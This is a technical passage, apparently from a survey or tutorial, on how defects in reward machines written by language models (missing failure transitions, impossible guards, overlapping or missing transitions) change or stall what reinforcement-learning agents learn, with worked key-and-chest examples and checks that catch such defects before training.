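Adding a backward transition for every loss would also be wrong. In BlockedUnlockPickup the agent can hold only one object at a time, so after unlocking the door it has to put down the key to pick up the box. The printed machine correctly has no lost-key transition at that point, because it would move the machine back a stage when the agent put down the key.

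### Rules for failure and reversal in a prompt

Parac and Ardon's prompt explicitly covers both failure and lost progress. The model must write a constraint such as "never pick up X" as transitions to the rejecting state inside the main task's machine, not as a separate machine. This is probably because the combined machine accepts only once every smaller machine has accepted, and a machine that only forbids something has no event on which to accept.

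The prompt describes what can change back in each environment, so the model doesn't have to work out which progress the agent can lose. In the robot-arm scene, an open drawer can close again and a released lock can re-engage, but a cube inside the drawer stays there when the drawer closes. Gemma got every robot-arm task right when it wrote separate machines from the expert's events, which shows that it can turn such a list into transitions. In the UnlockPickup task, GPT-4o had no such list and missed the reversal on its first attempt. One task with a different model is too little evidence to tell how often that happens.

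The prompt's reward of −1 for leaving the accepting state makes sense when machines are combined. The drawer's machine can accept while the window is still shut. If the arm then closes the drawer, the machine has to leave its accepting state, and the −1 cancels the reward it gave earlier. Without that transition, the combined machine would accept as soon as the window opened, even with the drawer shut.

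The prompt doesn't specify a reward for reaching the rejecting state. If a model writes 0, the agent will accept the risks worked out above. The equivalence check ignores rewards, so it wouldn't detect a different choice of reward.

Two of the twelve tasks contain a prohibition, one in GeoGrid (red, blue, then green object, no triangles) and one in MiniWorld-Pickup (red, blue, then green ball, no boxes). Agents trained on the expert's machines succeeded in 95% of episodes on the GeoGrid task but 56% on the MiniWorld task, the lowest rate of the four MiniWorld tasks. Adding correct labels to the expert's machine raised the MiniWorld rate only to 58%, so a correct failure state doesn't by itself produce an agent that avoids it.

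Extra rewards for progress can also draw an agent towards something it must avoid. Parac and Ardon estimate progress towards a guard with two conditions as the lower of the estimates for each condition. They found that this overestimates progress on the GeoGrid safety task and can mislead the agent. Next to a red triangle, for example, "red" seems almost reached and "not on a triangle" is still true, so the estimate is high where the agent should turn away.

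An absorbing failure state also makes false alarms permanent. If the labelling function wrongly reported lava on 2% of steps, the key-and-chest machine would complete an 18-step route without a false failure only 70% of the time. Parac and Ardon ran a similar test, flipping each GeoGrid label with a fixed probability. At a 2% flip rate, the machine's state was wrong at some point in 37% of safety episodes, and the success rate fell from 95% to 70%. Tracking a probability for each state, instead of a single current state, raised the success rate to 85%.

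### Failure states for harmless events

The opposite error is a transition to failure for something harmless or recoverable. In the key-and-chest machine, a model might send the agent to "failed" for opening the chest too early. The best route is unchanged at 18 steps and 0.835, so a fully trained agent behaves the same, but the error does harm earlier, during exploration. If random exploration were equally likely to reach the two keys and the chest in any order, the chest would come before at least one key in two-thirds of episodes. Those episodes would end there, although the agent could still have completed the task.

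Treating a recoverable loss as failure has a similar effect. If dropping the key ended the episode, random actions would end most episodes soon after the agent first made progress. With a backward transition instead, the agent could pick the key up again from the adjacent square.

Parac and Ardon's rule for strict orders in MiniWorld-Pickup makes every pickup except the next expected one a failure. In the task with the red, green and blue boxes, the room also contains three balls. Taking the blue box first makes the task impossible because the box vanishes, but taking a ball has no effect on the task, and the rule counts both as failures.

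Recording failure makes a large difference for an agent that picks up objects at random until none remain. If only the boxes count, it collects them in the right order in 1 of 6 episodes. If picking up a ball also counts as failure, its first three pickups must be the boxes in the right order, which happens in 1/6 × 1/5 × 1/4 = 1/120 of episodes.

Parac and Ardon's agents learned the MiniWorld tasks from recorded episodes in which, nine times out of ten, the agent walked to an object that advanced the task without causing a failure. They therefore didn't have to find the order by chance, as an agent exploring by itself would. For the task that forbids boxes, the odds are also 1 in 120, but there the instruction requires that order.

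## What happens when the accepting state cannot be reached?

A task automaton can have the right stages and still never reward the agent for finishing, because no episode reaches the accepting state. In some automata, no path of transitions leads there. In others, a path exists, but one of its guards is never true in the environment. A graph search quickly detects a missing path, but finding an impossible guard requires comparing the automaton with the environment.

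### On paper and in the environment

To find out which states are reachable on paper, start with the initial state and keep adding every state that some label leads to:

$$R_0 = \{u_0\}, \qquad R_{i+1} = R_i \cup \{\delta_u(u, \sigma) : u \in R_i,\ \sigma \in 2^P\}.$$

The search stops when a round adds no new states. For the key-and-chest machine, the search takes at most 6 × 16 = 96 table lookups. If the accepting state `uA` isn't in the final set, the machine accepts no trace. A task that repeats forever has no accepting state, so the search should instead look for a transition that gives a reward and can recur.

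An unreachable accepting state doesn't always stop the agent from learning the task, because a reward machine gives rewards on transitions. If the `opened_chest` transition is missing, every policy has a return of 0. If it is present but leads to a misnamed state, as in `(u3, u4, opened_chest, 1)`, the machine never accepts, but the agent still gets a reward of 1 at step 18 and learns the correct route.

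Reachability in the environment requires the same search over pairs of an environment state and an automaton state:

$$S_0 = \{(s_0, u_0)\}, \qquad S_{i+1} = S_i \cup \{(s', \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')))\},$$

for every pair $(s, u)$ in $S_i$, every action $a$ and every state $s'$ that the action can lead to. If the key-and-chest room had 100 squares, there would be at most 100 × 4 × 6 = 2,400 pairs, since the agent can have either key, both or neither. A robot arm seen through a camera has far too many states for this.

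A quicker test is to run the search on paper with only the labels that can occur, which in the key-and-chest room are 5 of the 16. Parac and Ardon use five events in GeoGrid, three for colours and two for shapes, which allows 32 labels. Only 7 of these occur, because every object has exactly one colour and one shape. The guard "red and green" therefore never fires, but it has the same form as "red and circle", which fires on the red circle, so a reader can't tell which guard works without knowing the environment.

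### Guards that never come true

One cause is a guard that requires two momentary events at the same step. Given the instruction "collect the red key and the blue key", a model could easily copy the "and" into the guard `got_red and got_blue`. The keys lie on different squares, so no label contains both events.

Lasting events don't always solve this. In the MiniGrid tasks that Creus Castanyer and colleagues use, the agent carries one object at a time, so a guard that requires it to hold both keys could never fire, although the same guard would work in the key-and-chest room.

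Another cause is an event name that the labelling function doesn't define. For example, a transition may require `got_red` when the code defines `has_red`. Some programs would stop with an error, which is the better outcome. Others would treat the unknown event as false, so the transition would never fire. Creus Castanyer and colleagues tell the critic to check that every event has a function with exactly the same name, but a few lines of code could check this more reliably. A function can also exist and never return true, as `reached_goal` would in KeyCorridor, which has no goal square.

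The hardest cause to spot is a condition that an earlier stage has made impossible. In the XLand-MiniGrid task, making the red circle uses up the blue pyramid. If the room has only one blue pyramid, a machine that waits for the red circle and then for the agent to hold the blue pyramid can never finish. Each event can occur on its own, so a search with the possible labels misses the error. Only the search over pairs finds it, because that search tracks which objects are left.

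Another XLand-MiniGrid rule replaces an object as soon as the agent holds it. If the environment applies this rule to a pyramid before the labelling function reads the new state, "the agent holds the pyramid" is never true, even on the step when the agent picks it up.

### What the agent learns

Here is the key-and-chest machine with the impossible guard, without its lava lines:

```
(u0, u1, got_red and got_blue, 0)
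(u1, uA, opened_chest, 1)
```

Every policy has value 0. Q-learning's estimates start at zero and each update moves them towards 0 + 0.99 × 0 = 0, so they never change. The agent doesn't learn to avoid lava either, because "failed" has the same value as every other state.

Now suppose that the model adds a reward of 0.2 for the first key:

```
(u0, u1, got_red or got_blue, 0.2)
(u1, u2, got_red and got_blue, 0)
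(u2, uA, opened_chest, 1)
```

The blue key is 4 steps away and worth 0.2 × 0.99⁴ = 0.192, while the red key is worth 0.181. The agent takes the blue key, and after that no action earns any reward, so it may stand still, wander or walk into lava. Adding even a tiny penalty for each step makes walking into lava the best choice, because only failure ends the penalties.

With noisy labels, an impossible guard can still fire by mistake. If the labelling function sometimes reported both pickups at once, that error would be the agent's only way to get the chest reward, and the agent would learn to seek out the situations that cause it.

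### How to tell it from an exploration failure

In training, an impossible guard looks like an ordinary exploration failure. The return stays at zero in both cases, because even a correct machine gives no reward until the agent completes the task by chance. The usual response is to train for longer or encourage more exploration, but neither can satisfy an impossible guard.

Three logs make it possible to tell the cases apart. The table shows what each log would contain in the key-and-chest task if the agent explored too little, if the guard required both pickups at once, or if the labelling function didn't define `got_red`.

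| Log | Too little exploration | Impossible guard | `got_red` undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps on which `got_red` is true | few or none | one for each pickup of the red key | none, although the agent picks up the key |
| Episodes with both pickups, from the simulator's own record | few or none | some | some |
| Machine's state after both pickups | "both" | "no key" | "blue" |

The last row is decisive because a single episode in which the agent has picked up both keys while the machine is still in "no key" proves that the machine or its labels are wrong.

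These logs have to include early episodes, when the agent still moves at random. With the reward of 0.2, a trained agent stops after the blue key, so its later episodes contain no second pickup and look like an exploration failure. This problem doesn't arise in a scripted run, where a person or a short program walks the agent to the blue key, the red key and the chest, and records the label and the machine's state at each step. Feeding the machine a hand-written trace tests less because it bypasses the labelling function.

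A return that rises early and then stalls can occur even when the accepting state is reachable. In the robotics tasks from Meta-World, the first rewards that GPT-4o wrote led the agent to grasp the object without moving it to its destination. The machine had a path to success, and a person fixed the problem by rescaling some rewards. In such a case, the log would show that the object rarely came near the destination. With an impossible guard, the agent can carry out the whole instruction and the machine still doesn't advance to the next state.

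### The Craftium machine as printed

Creus Castanyer and colleagues print a machine for Craftium in which the agent has to collect wood, stone, iron and a diamond. The listing declares the states `u0` to `u3` and gives these transitions and rewards:

| Event | Transition | Reward | Transition to which the reward belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_wood` | `u0` to `u1` | 0.25 | `u0` to `u1` |
| `get_stone` | `u1` to `u2` | 0.5 | `u0` to `u1` |
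| `get_iron` | `u2` to `u3` | 0.75 | `u0` to `u1` |
| `get_diamond` | `u3` to `u4` | 1.25 | `u0` to `u1` |

Only wood moves the machine from `u0` to `u1`. If the agent gets stone while the machine is in `u0`, the machine stays there. Stone moves it from `u1` to `u2`, but that move has no reward. Read literally, the machine therefore gives a reward of 0.25 for wood and nothing afterwards, although the four rewards add up to 2.75. The diamond leads to `u4`, which the listing doesn't declare. Depending on the program, this might cause an error or create the state.

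An agent trained on this machine alone would gather wood and have no reason to look for stone. In ARM-FM it would also receive the environment's reward for the diamond and a description of each new stage, but these are unlikely to be enough. Without a machine, the agent made minimal progress on this task, and in the XLand-MiniGrid test, descriptions without the machine's rewards gave only a weak learning signal.

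The paper reports that the agent consistently completed the whole sequence. The code that ran probably gave each reward on its own transition, unlike the printed listing. In the other five printed machines, all 31 reward lines match a transition, which supports this reading. Anyone reusing the Craftium machine should check it against the code or the latest version of the paper.

The slips are evidence about language models if GPT-4o wrote them, but not if someone introduced them while preparing the appendix. If GPT-4o did write them, the critic missed them, and no person intervened on this task.

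Even when each reward is on its intended transition, the rewards don't meet an assumption behind the paper's guarantee that its machines preserve the best policy. The guarantee assumes that the final reward is larger than everything the agent can earn before it, but wood, stone and iron together give 1.5, while the diamond gives 1.25. This probably did no harm, because the agent keeps its earlier rewards when it goes on to the diamond.

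### Accepting too early

In the opposite error, the machine enters the accepting state too soon, sometimes on the first step. Suppose a model writes a separate machine for the lava rule, with the transition `(u0, uA, not on_lava, 1)`. The agent doesn't start on lava, so the machine accepts at step 1 whatever the agent does. Every policy then has a value of 0.99, so the agent has nothing to learn. A lasting condition that already holds, such as "the drawer is closed" in a room where the drawer starts closed, has the same effect.

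If a program combines this machine with the ones for the two keys, the task doesn't end at step 1, because the other machines still have to accept. But the lava machine has reached an absorbing state and no longer reacts to lava, so the agent can cross the lava strip from the previous section and finish in 12 steps.

A model can also write a machine that tests a condition too late. Huang and colleagues examined 50 faulty state machines and found that 32% tested a condition at the wrong stage. In their example, the device enters its "disconnected" state almost unconditionally, and the machine checks whether this is the first connection only after that. A machine with the same error in the key-and-chest task would move to "done" whenever the chest opens and check for the keys afterwards. The agent receives its reward on entering "done", so it would already have received 0.914 for walking straight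 to the chest.

Tests that contain only correct traces don't detect early acceptance. In experiments by Shelat and colleagues, the Gemini automaton that wrongly accepted "aaa" also accepted the valid strings "aaaa" and "aaab", so it would have passed a test with only those two. A useful test cuts the last label off each accepted trace and checks that the machine rejects the rest.

Wrong labels can also push a correct machine into its accepting state. In Parac and Ardon's robot-arm scene, the vision-language model labelled the window as fully open in 40% of the frames where it was fully open and in about 30% of the frames where it wasn't (the second figure is derived from the published precision). A machine that treated these labels as correct would often accept before the window was fully open. On the task of opening the drawer and the window, agents trained with such a machine succeeded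 in 59% of episodes, compared with 98% when the method kept a probability for each machine state.

A stage for unlocking the window helps because the model judged the lock correctly in 97% of frames. But once the window is unlocked, a single false "fully open" judgment can still complete that part of the task.

### Checks before training

Some of these faults are easy to find automatically. In *Guiding LLM-based Smart Contract Generation with Finite State Machine*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2025) have a language model write a state machine before it writes a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). A format check then requires the machine to declare its initial state, the target of every transition and every event that triggers one. A graph check requires every state to be reachable from the initial one, and the graph to have loops but no self-loops.

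The format check would have caught the undeclared `u4` in the Craftium listing but missed the misplaced rewards, which need a separate test that matches every reward to a transition. With one small model, the full method raised the share of contracts that compiled from 36.9% to 95.1%. The method also included extra training and compiler feedback, so the increase doesn't show how many faulty machines the checks caught.

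The ban on self-loops doesn't suit task automata. A contract changes state only when someone calls it, but a task automaton reads a label at every step and has to wait while the agent walks. In the full key-and-chest table, 21 of the 30 cells are self-loops. The nine-line version leaves them out and would satisfy the ban, but it would still fail the graph check, because the agent can't lose a key and the machine has no loops other than self-loops.

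A search backwards from the accepting state can catch errors that a search from the start misses. Suppose the line `(u2, u3, got_red, 0)` is missing from the key-and-chest machine. Every state is still reachable from the start, so Luo and colleagues' reachability test finds no error. But no path leads from `u2` to `uA`, so the backward search misses `u2`, when it should find every state except the failure state. An agent that takes the blue key first can't finish, and the best route is now red, blue, chest, which takes 30 steps and is worth 0.740.

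Neither search detects an impossible guard, but Parac and Ardon's method already produces something that could. To correct for wrong labels, they have the language model estimate $P(\sigma \mid u)$, the probability of each true label $\sigma$ when the machine is in state $u$. A transition out of $u$ with guard $\varphi$ can fire only if

$$\sum_{\sigma \text{ satisfies } \varphi} P(\sigma \mid u) > 0.$$

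For `got_red and got_blue` in the key-and-chest room, the sum should be 0. Because the probabilities depend on the state, the test could also catch a second `got_red` after the agent has taken the only red key. Gemma's estimates matched the expert's in 119 of 120 runs, although Parac and Ardon don't report using them to test guards. A model that wrongly assumes two events can coincide would probably make the same mistake in its estimates, so labels from recorded episodes are safer to use when available.

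## What happens when two transitions apply at once, or none does?

In each state, a task automaton needs exactly one transition for every label. It is *deterministic* if no label satisfies the guards of two transitions out of the same state, and *complete* if, in every state, every label satisfies at least one guard. Language models sometimes write automata that lack one or both of these properties, and the program that runs such an automaton then has to choose the next state by some convention. That convention becomes part of the task, although it appears in neither the instruction nor the automaton.

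### An answer for every label

With $n$ events there are $2^n$ labels, so a machine with five events must specify what happens for 32 labels in each state. To avoid writing 32 lines per state, each transition has a guard that names only the events that matter and covers every label that agrees with it. In GeoGrid, where the events are three colours and two shapes, the guard "red" covers 16 of the 32 labels. The guard "red and circle" covers 8, all of which also satisfy "red". If two transitions out of the same state have these guards, an agent that reaches the red circle triggers both at once.

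A program can find such overlaps without knowing the task. Parac and Ardon prompt for guards written as alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative lists events that must be true or must be false. Two alternatives exclude each other only if one requires an event to be true and the other requires it to be false. Two guards can't both be true if every alternative in one excludes every alternative in the other. For example, "red" overlaps with "red and circle", but "red and not circle" excludes "red and circle". To check completeness, the program can try all 32 labels in every state.

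The correct nine-line machine for the key-and-chest task fails both tests. Its four unfinished states and 16 labels make 64 combinations. Exactly one guard is true in 30 of them, two or more are true in 20, and none in 14. In "no key", for example, a label with both `got_red` and `got_blue` satisfies two guards. The overlaps are harmless because the room produces only five labels, and none of them satisfies two guards out of the same state. The KeyCorridor machine as printed is safe for the same reason. One guard out of `u2` requires the agent to stand in the purple doorway and another requires it to stand in the red doorway, and it can't stand in both at once.

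Parac and Ardon have a stricter rule that guards out of the same state must exclude one another, even on labels that never occur. But their prompt recommends "red and circle" and "red and triangle" as guards that tell two objects apart, and a label with red, circle and triangle would satisfy both. These guards exclude one another only because no object has two shapes.

How much a formal overlap matters therefore depends on the environment. In GeoGrid, only 7 of the 32 labels occur. The robot-arm scene also has five events, but all 32 of its labels can occur under the physical constraints in the prompt. The arm can lock the drawer and the window whether they are open or closed, and the cube stays inside the drawer when the drawer closes. A strict test would flag many overlaps in GeoGrid that never occur, but every overlap it flagged in the robot-arm scene could occur.

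### A chest at the edge of the lava

Suppose that the chest now stands at the edge of the lava, and that the agent can open it from either of two neighbouring squares. One is dry and 6 steps from the red key, as before. The other is covered in lava and only 4 steps away. An agent that opens the chest from the lava square produces the label {`opened_chest`, `on_lava`}, which satisfies the guards of two lines:

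```
(u3, uA, opened_chest, 1)
(u3, uR, on_lava, 0)
```

The instruction forbids stepping on lava, so the correct next state is "failed". What the agent learns depends on how the program handles two transitions that apply at once.

| Convention | Value of the route over the lava square (16 steps) | Value of the dry route (18 steps) | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First matching line wins, chest line first | 0.851 | 0.835 | step on the lava |
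| First matching line wins, lava line first | 0 | 0.835 | stay dry |
| Random choice with equal odds | 0.426 | 0.835 | stay dry |
| Stop with an error | none | none | nothing until someone fixes the machine |

In the nine-line listing, the chest line comes before all the lava lines, so a program that applies the first matching line would reward the violation.

Automata textbooks use another convention, in which a nondeterministic automaton follows every matching transition and accepts if any resulting path ends in an accepting state. Here the machine would be in "done" and "failed" at once, which counts as accepting, so the violation would again succeed. The textbook rule also doesn't determine the step's reward, because it was made for machines that only accept or reject.

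Sometimes both transitions fire in sequence. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) presents the same machine as a diagram and as a short program. In the diagram, each state has one arrow for an event and one for its negation, so exactly one applies. The program checks each stage in turn with a separate "if" statement. If the events for two successive stages were true in the same step, the program would advance two stages while the diagram advanced one. If the statements were in reverse order, the program would also advance only one.

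Narrowing one of the guards fixes this. Changing the chest line to `opened_chest and not on_lava` makes the machine deterministic for this label and sends the agent to "failed". Changing the lava line to `on_lava and not opened_chest` also makes it deterministic, but rewards the agent despite the violation. A format check can force the model to choose, but the right choice depends on the instruction.

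A test for this overlap has to add `on_lava` to a label that already contains another event. Doing this to the two shortest accepted sequences of the key-and-chest machine gives six traces, all of which the machine should reject. Inserting a separate lava step between the labels of an accepted trace exposes a missing failure transition, but not this overlap.

### An overlap in the Meta-World machine

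Creus Castanver and colleagues formally define a labelling function that returns a single event per step, so under that definition two events can't apply at once. But the event code they print for other tasks consists of separate true-or-false functions, and several of these can return true in the same step. Their printed training algorithm doesn't specify how to choose one of those events.

This matters for the machine that they print for Meta-World, in which a robot arm grasps an object and takes it to a goal. Three lines lead from `u2`, where the arm holds the object, to other states. As printed, they come in this order:

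| Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| `not_grasp_success` | `u0` | −0.40 |
| `object_near_goal` | `u3` | 0.80 |
| `success` | `u4` | 1.50 |

An object that has reached its goal is presumably also near it. If both events become true on the same step and the machine takes the first matching transition, it gives a reward of 0.80 and moves to `u3`. If `success` still holds on the next step, it gives another 1.50 and moves to `u4`, for a total of 2.30. If the `success` line came first, the machine would go straight to `u4` and give only 1.50.

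With the `success` line first, the agent would also have a reason to slow down. It could still earn 2.30 by stopping just short of the goal for one step, so that `object_near_goal` became true alone. With a discount factor of 0.99, the extra 0.80 justifies a delay of up to 75 steps. The agent would finish the task either way, so this overlap probably does little harm beyond the delay.

Losing the grasp at the goal is potentially worse. Suppose that the arm releases the object and it lands in place on the same step. By the printed order, `not_grasp_success` wins, and the machine pays −0.40 and returns to `u0`. No line for `success` leads out of `u0`, so the machine can't reach its last state until the arm picks the object up again. (The same backward line also creates a reward cycle.)

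Creus Castanver and colleagues don't include the event code for Meta-World, so it isn't clear how often either overlap occurred. If the "near" area is wider than the "success" area, the object will usually enter it first, and the machine will already be in `u3` when the task succeeds. The two events coincide only if the object crosses both boundaries in one step or the code uses the same distance for both. The agent also received the environment's own reward for success, which doesn't depend on the order of the lines.

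Two lines can also lead to the same next state but conflict on the reward. In the printed UnlockToUnlock machine, two lines go from `u4` to `u5`, one with a reward of 0.3 and the other with a reward of 1. A check that compares only next states would miss this conflict.

### When no transition applies

If no guard is true, a program can keep the machine in its current state, send it to the failure state, or stop with an error. We can compare these conventions by removing the four lava lines from the nine-line machine and adding one line per state that makes the machine wait when no event occurs. The room has the strip of lava between the keys, and this strip shortens the route from 18 steps to 12.

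| | Stay in place | Reject | Stop with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the chest too early | no effect | the episode fails | the run stops |
| The agent steps on lava | no effect | the episode fails | the run stops |
| Task that the machine defines | both keys, then the chest | both keys, then the chest, with no lava and no early opening | undefined for both cases |
| Best route | across the lava, 12 steps, 0.886 | around the lava, 18 steps, 0.835 | none, because exploration soon stops the run |

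None of the three conventions matches the instruction. Staying in the current state permits contact with lava. Rejecting restores the lava rule but also forbids opening the chest early, which the instruction allows. Without the four added waiting lines, the last two conventions would end every episode at step 1, because the first label is empty.

Teaching tools for automata commonly use the reject convention. *FSM Builder* (Robson, Ruggerio and Erickson, 2024) describes an exercise tool in which students draw automata that a program grades. Students must normally draw a transition for every character in every state. If an exercise lets them leave some out, the missing transitions lead to an invisible "dump state" that rejects.

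In one of the exercises, the automaton must accept all strings of 0s and 1s with at least three 0s. The reference solution has four states and eight transitions, five of which are self-loops. If the self-loops are removed and the machine rejects when a transition is missing, it accepts only the string "000". If it stays in its current state instead, it still accepts exactly the strings with at least three 0s.

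Staying in place suits task automata better because nothing happens on most steps. Parac and Ardon's method of splitting a task into separate machines depends on this convention. The small machine for the red key has no line for `got_blue`, so under the reject convention it would fail as soon as the agent picked up the blue key. Language models have presumably read many textbook automata, so they may mix up the two conventions, but none of the studies discussed here has tested this.

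A program could also send unlisted labels to a terminal state that stands for both success and failure. If the reward depends only on the states before and after a transition, as in the 2018 definition of reward machines, the machine can then reward the agent by mistake. Suppose the key-and-chest machine has a waiting line for the empty label in every unfinished state except "both". An empty label in "both" would then lead to the terminal state and give a reward of 1. The agent would get this reward at step 13, one step after taking the second key, for a value of 0.878, and would never go to the chest.

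Missing transitions can also distort a comparison between two machines. They were the most common fault when GPT-4o copied machines from a description. Nguena Timo and colleagues run the generated machine and the original side by side and look for an input sequence on which the outputs differ. Their procedure follows an input only where both machines have a transition for it, so if the generated machine lacks one transition and is otherwise correct, the comparison finds no difference. The procedure is therefore reliable only for complete machines, and one of their repair methods fills in missing transitions before testing.

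### What "else" hides

Creus Castanver and colleagues have the model end each state's list with an "else" line, such as `(u1, else) -> u1`, which covers every event missing from the other lines. This writes the convention into the machine, so two programs can't interpret a missing event differently. But as with Parac and Ardon's prompt, which leaves out self-loops, a reader can't tell whether the model omitted an event on purpose or by mistake.

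An "else" line also makes a completeness check useless, because a state that has one can never lack a transition. The critic in ARM-FM has to check that the machine either handles every change in an important condition or covers it with "else", so a forgotten event passes if the state has an "else" line. In the first UnlockPickup machine, for example, an "else" line would have covered the dropped key and kept the machine in "has key".

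A simple remedy would be to have the model list the events it ignores in each state. The key-and-chest machine has four unfinished states and four events, so there are 16 state-event pairs. Nine have a transition, and the model would have to list the other seven as ignored. If it forgot the line `(u2, u3, got_red, 0)`, only 15 pairs would have an entry, and a program could report the missing one. The model might instead list `got_red` as ignored in "blue", but a person could easily spot that error.

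Even this remedy covers only events that have been defined. In ARM-FM, the model writes one function for each event in the machine and no others, so if the machine has no event for a dropped key, no label will contain that event. With Parac and Ardon's shared event list, an event missing from one machine may still be defined because another task needs it.

### Random choices and value estimates

Suppose the program picks at random, with equal odds, whenever two transitions apply. In "both", stepping onto the lava square beside the chest gives a reward of 1 half of the time and 0 otherwise. Q-learning's estimate for that step moves towards 1 after some visits and towards 0 after others. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the new value, the estimate will hover around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the learning rate shrinks over time, the estimate settles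 at 0.5.

Learning still converges because a random choice with fixed odds is another chance event in the product. But the agent learns the best policy for a task in which the violation succeeds half the time. It will step on the lava whenever this saves at least 69 steps, since $0.99^{69}$ is just under 0.5.

The choice can also be random between runs but fixed within each one. A Python program that keeps the transitions in an unordered set may iterate over them in a different order each time it starts. Some training runs would then always reward the violation, and others never would. The best returns in the two groups would be 0.851 and 0.835, a difference that is easy to miss in an averaged learning curve, even though agents in one group would step on lava in every episode. If both orders were equally likely, three runs would all resolve the overlap the same way a quarter of the time,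 and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

Some learning algorithms look up transitions in the machine more than once per step. QRM, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced with reward machines, keeps separate estimates for every machine state and updates all of them at each step by looking up where the label would have led from each state. An agent with no keys that steps onto the lava square beside the chest therefore also changes the estimates for "both". If the program chooses randomly at every lookup, the agent may land in "failed" while the update uses "done". The ARM-FM training algorithm avoids this by storing the machine's next state with each step and reusing it.

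The extra lookups make gaps easier to find. In the key-and-chest task, QRM checks four states on every step instead of one, so a program that stops at missing entries would stop earlier, perhaps before the agent reached the faulty state.

### How the defects show in logs

A useful log records the machine's state, the label, the number of true guards and the next state at each step. If the machine chooses at random among matching transitions, an overlap shows up as the same state and label followed by different next states. If it always takes the first match, the same state and label always lead to the same next state, so the overlap is visible only in the guard count.

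Gaps are harder to see when the machine stays in place, because a correct machine also stays in place on most steps. Listing every combination of a state and a non-empty label that left the machine in the same state helps reveal them. For the correct key-and-chest machine, this list has three entries: `opened_chest` in "no key", in "red" and in "blue". If the machine lacks the lava lines, the list can have four more, with `on_lava` in each unfinished state. A person who knows the instruction can check seven entries quickly. Lasting events make the list longer, because a key in the agent's hand can make every label non-empty. The program should therefore record only steps on which the label changes.

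Under the reject convention, gaps cause episodes to end early, and the last label of each failed episode points to the missing line. Gaps are easiest to notice when the machine raises an error, provided that the message is clear. Morazán and Des Rosiers (2019) studied this with students who wrote automata in a programming library. If a student declared a state as `A` but typed `a` in the transitions, the machine found no transition to follow and stopped with an obscure message about an empty list. They changed the library to check the whole machine before running it and to report every faulty line at once. The new messages don't suggest a fix, because the right one might be to declare another state, correct the spelling or name a different state.

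In a test with 19 students, those who saw the new messages left between 9% and 29% fewer errors unresolved, depending on the program. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Most students considered one program finished once the messages stopped, although it still had an error that no message covered. A language model that repairs its own machine could stop too early in the same way. If the message is "two transitions apply in `u3` when `opened_chest` and `on_lava` are both true", deleting either line removes the message, but deleting the lava line leaves a machine that rewards the agent despite the violation.

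FSM Builder shows students strings that their automaton gets wrong. For a string that the automaton wrongly accepts, the tool also shows the sequence of states that led there. A similar message for the chest at the edge of the lava would show the trace {`got_blue`}, {`got_red`}, {`opened_chest`, `on_lava`} and its two possible end states, "done" and "failed". Anyone who has read the instruction could then choose between them.

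## When does a defect change the agent's goal, and when does it only slow learning?

A learning agent's goal is set entirely by its rewards. A defect in a task automaton changes that goal if the behaviour with the highest return no longer follows the instruction, or follows it by a worse route. If the best behaviour stays the same, the defect can only make it harder to find. Which of these happens depends on the defect and on how the agent uses the automaton.

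### Three uses of a generated machine

Parac and Ardon train agents on the machine's reward alone. In ARM-FM, Creus Castanver and colleagues add the machine's reward to the environment's reward. *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues, 2024) introduces LARL-RM, which uses the automaton only as advice. The agent learns from the environment's reward and discards the automaton when experience contradicts it.

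To compare the three in the key-and-chest room, suppose the simulator also gives a reward of 1 when the agent has actually followed the instruction and then ends the episode. The agent can see which keys it holds and whether it has touched lava. Reaching the machine's accepting state ends the episode only if the machine's reward is the only one. The entries below follow from the distances and the discount factor, not from experiments. Numbers in brackets are discounted returns.

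| Defect | Machine's reward alone | Added to the environment's reward | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both key stages missing | straight to the chest, 9 steps | correct route, 18 steps (1.67, against 1.62 for opening the chest first) | correct route |
| Red key forced first | red, blue, chest, 30 steps | the same 30 steps (1.48, against 0.83 for the short route) | correct route, after one blue-first success |
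| Lava lines missing, with the lava strip between the keys | across the lava, 12 steps | around the lava, 18 steps | around the lava |
| Guard that needs both pickups at once | nothing to learn | correct route, but the machine is no help in finding it | correct route, after one success |
| Chest line placed before the lava line, chest at the edge of the lava | over the lava square, 16 steps | dry route, 18 steps | dry route |
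| Dropped blue key not recorded | leaves the key behind | goes back for it (1.77, against 1.73) | goes back for it |
| "both" and "done" merged | opens the chest again and again | opens it once, which ends the episode | opens it once |
| Reward for every pickup, no cost for dropping | picks up and drops a key forever | the same | correct route |

Adding the environment's reward restores the intended behaviour in six of the eight rows. If a machine rewards the wrong behaviour only once, the agent can still earn the reward for the right one, and in this room it is quickest to earn both together. In some rows, though, the environment's reward is not much larger than it needs to be. With the key stages missing, the agent would open the chest first if that reward were less than about 0.6. It would still follow the instruction by fetching the keys afterwards, but only after a pointless detour.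 Touching the lava is a more serious error because it permanently rules out the environment's reward. The agent crosses the strip if that reward is below about 0.06.

The forced order persists because the machine's reward of 1 is large enough to justify a 12-step detour. The defect in the last row persists because the agent can collect pickup rewards without ever finishing the episode.

Both of the safer uses need an environment that can detect success without the machine. MiniGrid and Meta-World can, because their designers programmed a success check. A robot that relies only on a camera may have no such check, which would leave the machine's reward as its only signal of success. The safer uses may therefore be unavailable in the setting where a generated machine would save the most work.

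### How experience overrules an automaton

In LARL-RM, the agent keeps a current guess at the true reward machine. After each episode, a program compares the rewards this guess predicts with those the environment gave. If they differ, it stores the trace and looks for the smallest machine that reproduces every stored trace. The language model's automaton narrows this search, because the new guess must not give a positive reward on any label sequence that the automaton rejects. The program encodes the search for a machine with $n$ states as a logical formula and passes it to a solver, starting at $n = 1$ and increasing $n$ until the solver finds one.

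Suppose the agent first succeeds in the key-and-chest room by taking the blue key, then the red key, then opening the chest. Without advice, the smallest machine that explains this has one state and gives a reward of 1 whenever the chest opens. The agent then walks straight to the chest, gets no reward, and has to guess again. Its next guess might be "the red key, then the chest", which also fails. A correct automaton rules out both guesses. An automaton without the blue-key stage is wrong, but it still helps because it rules out the first guess.

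Alsadat and colleagues call an automaton *compatible* if it accepts every label sequence that ends in a positive reward. The definition treats the two directions of error differently:

- An automaton that accepts too much, such as one with a missing stage or no lava rule, is compatible. Nothing ever contradicts it, and the only loss is weaker guidance.
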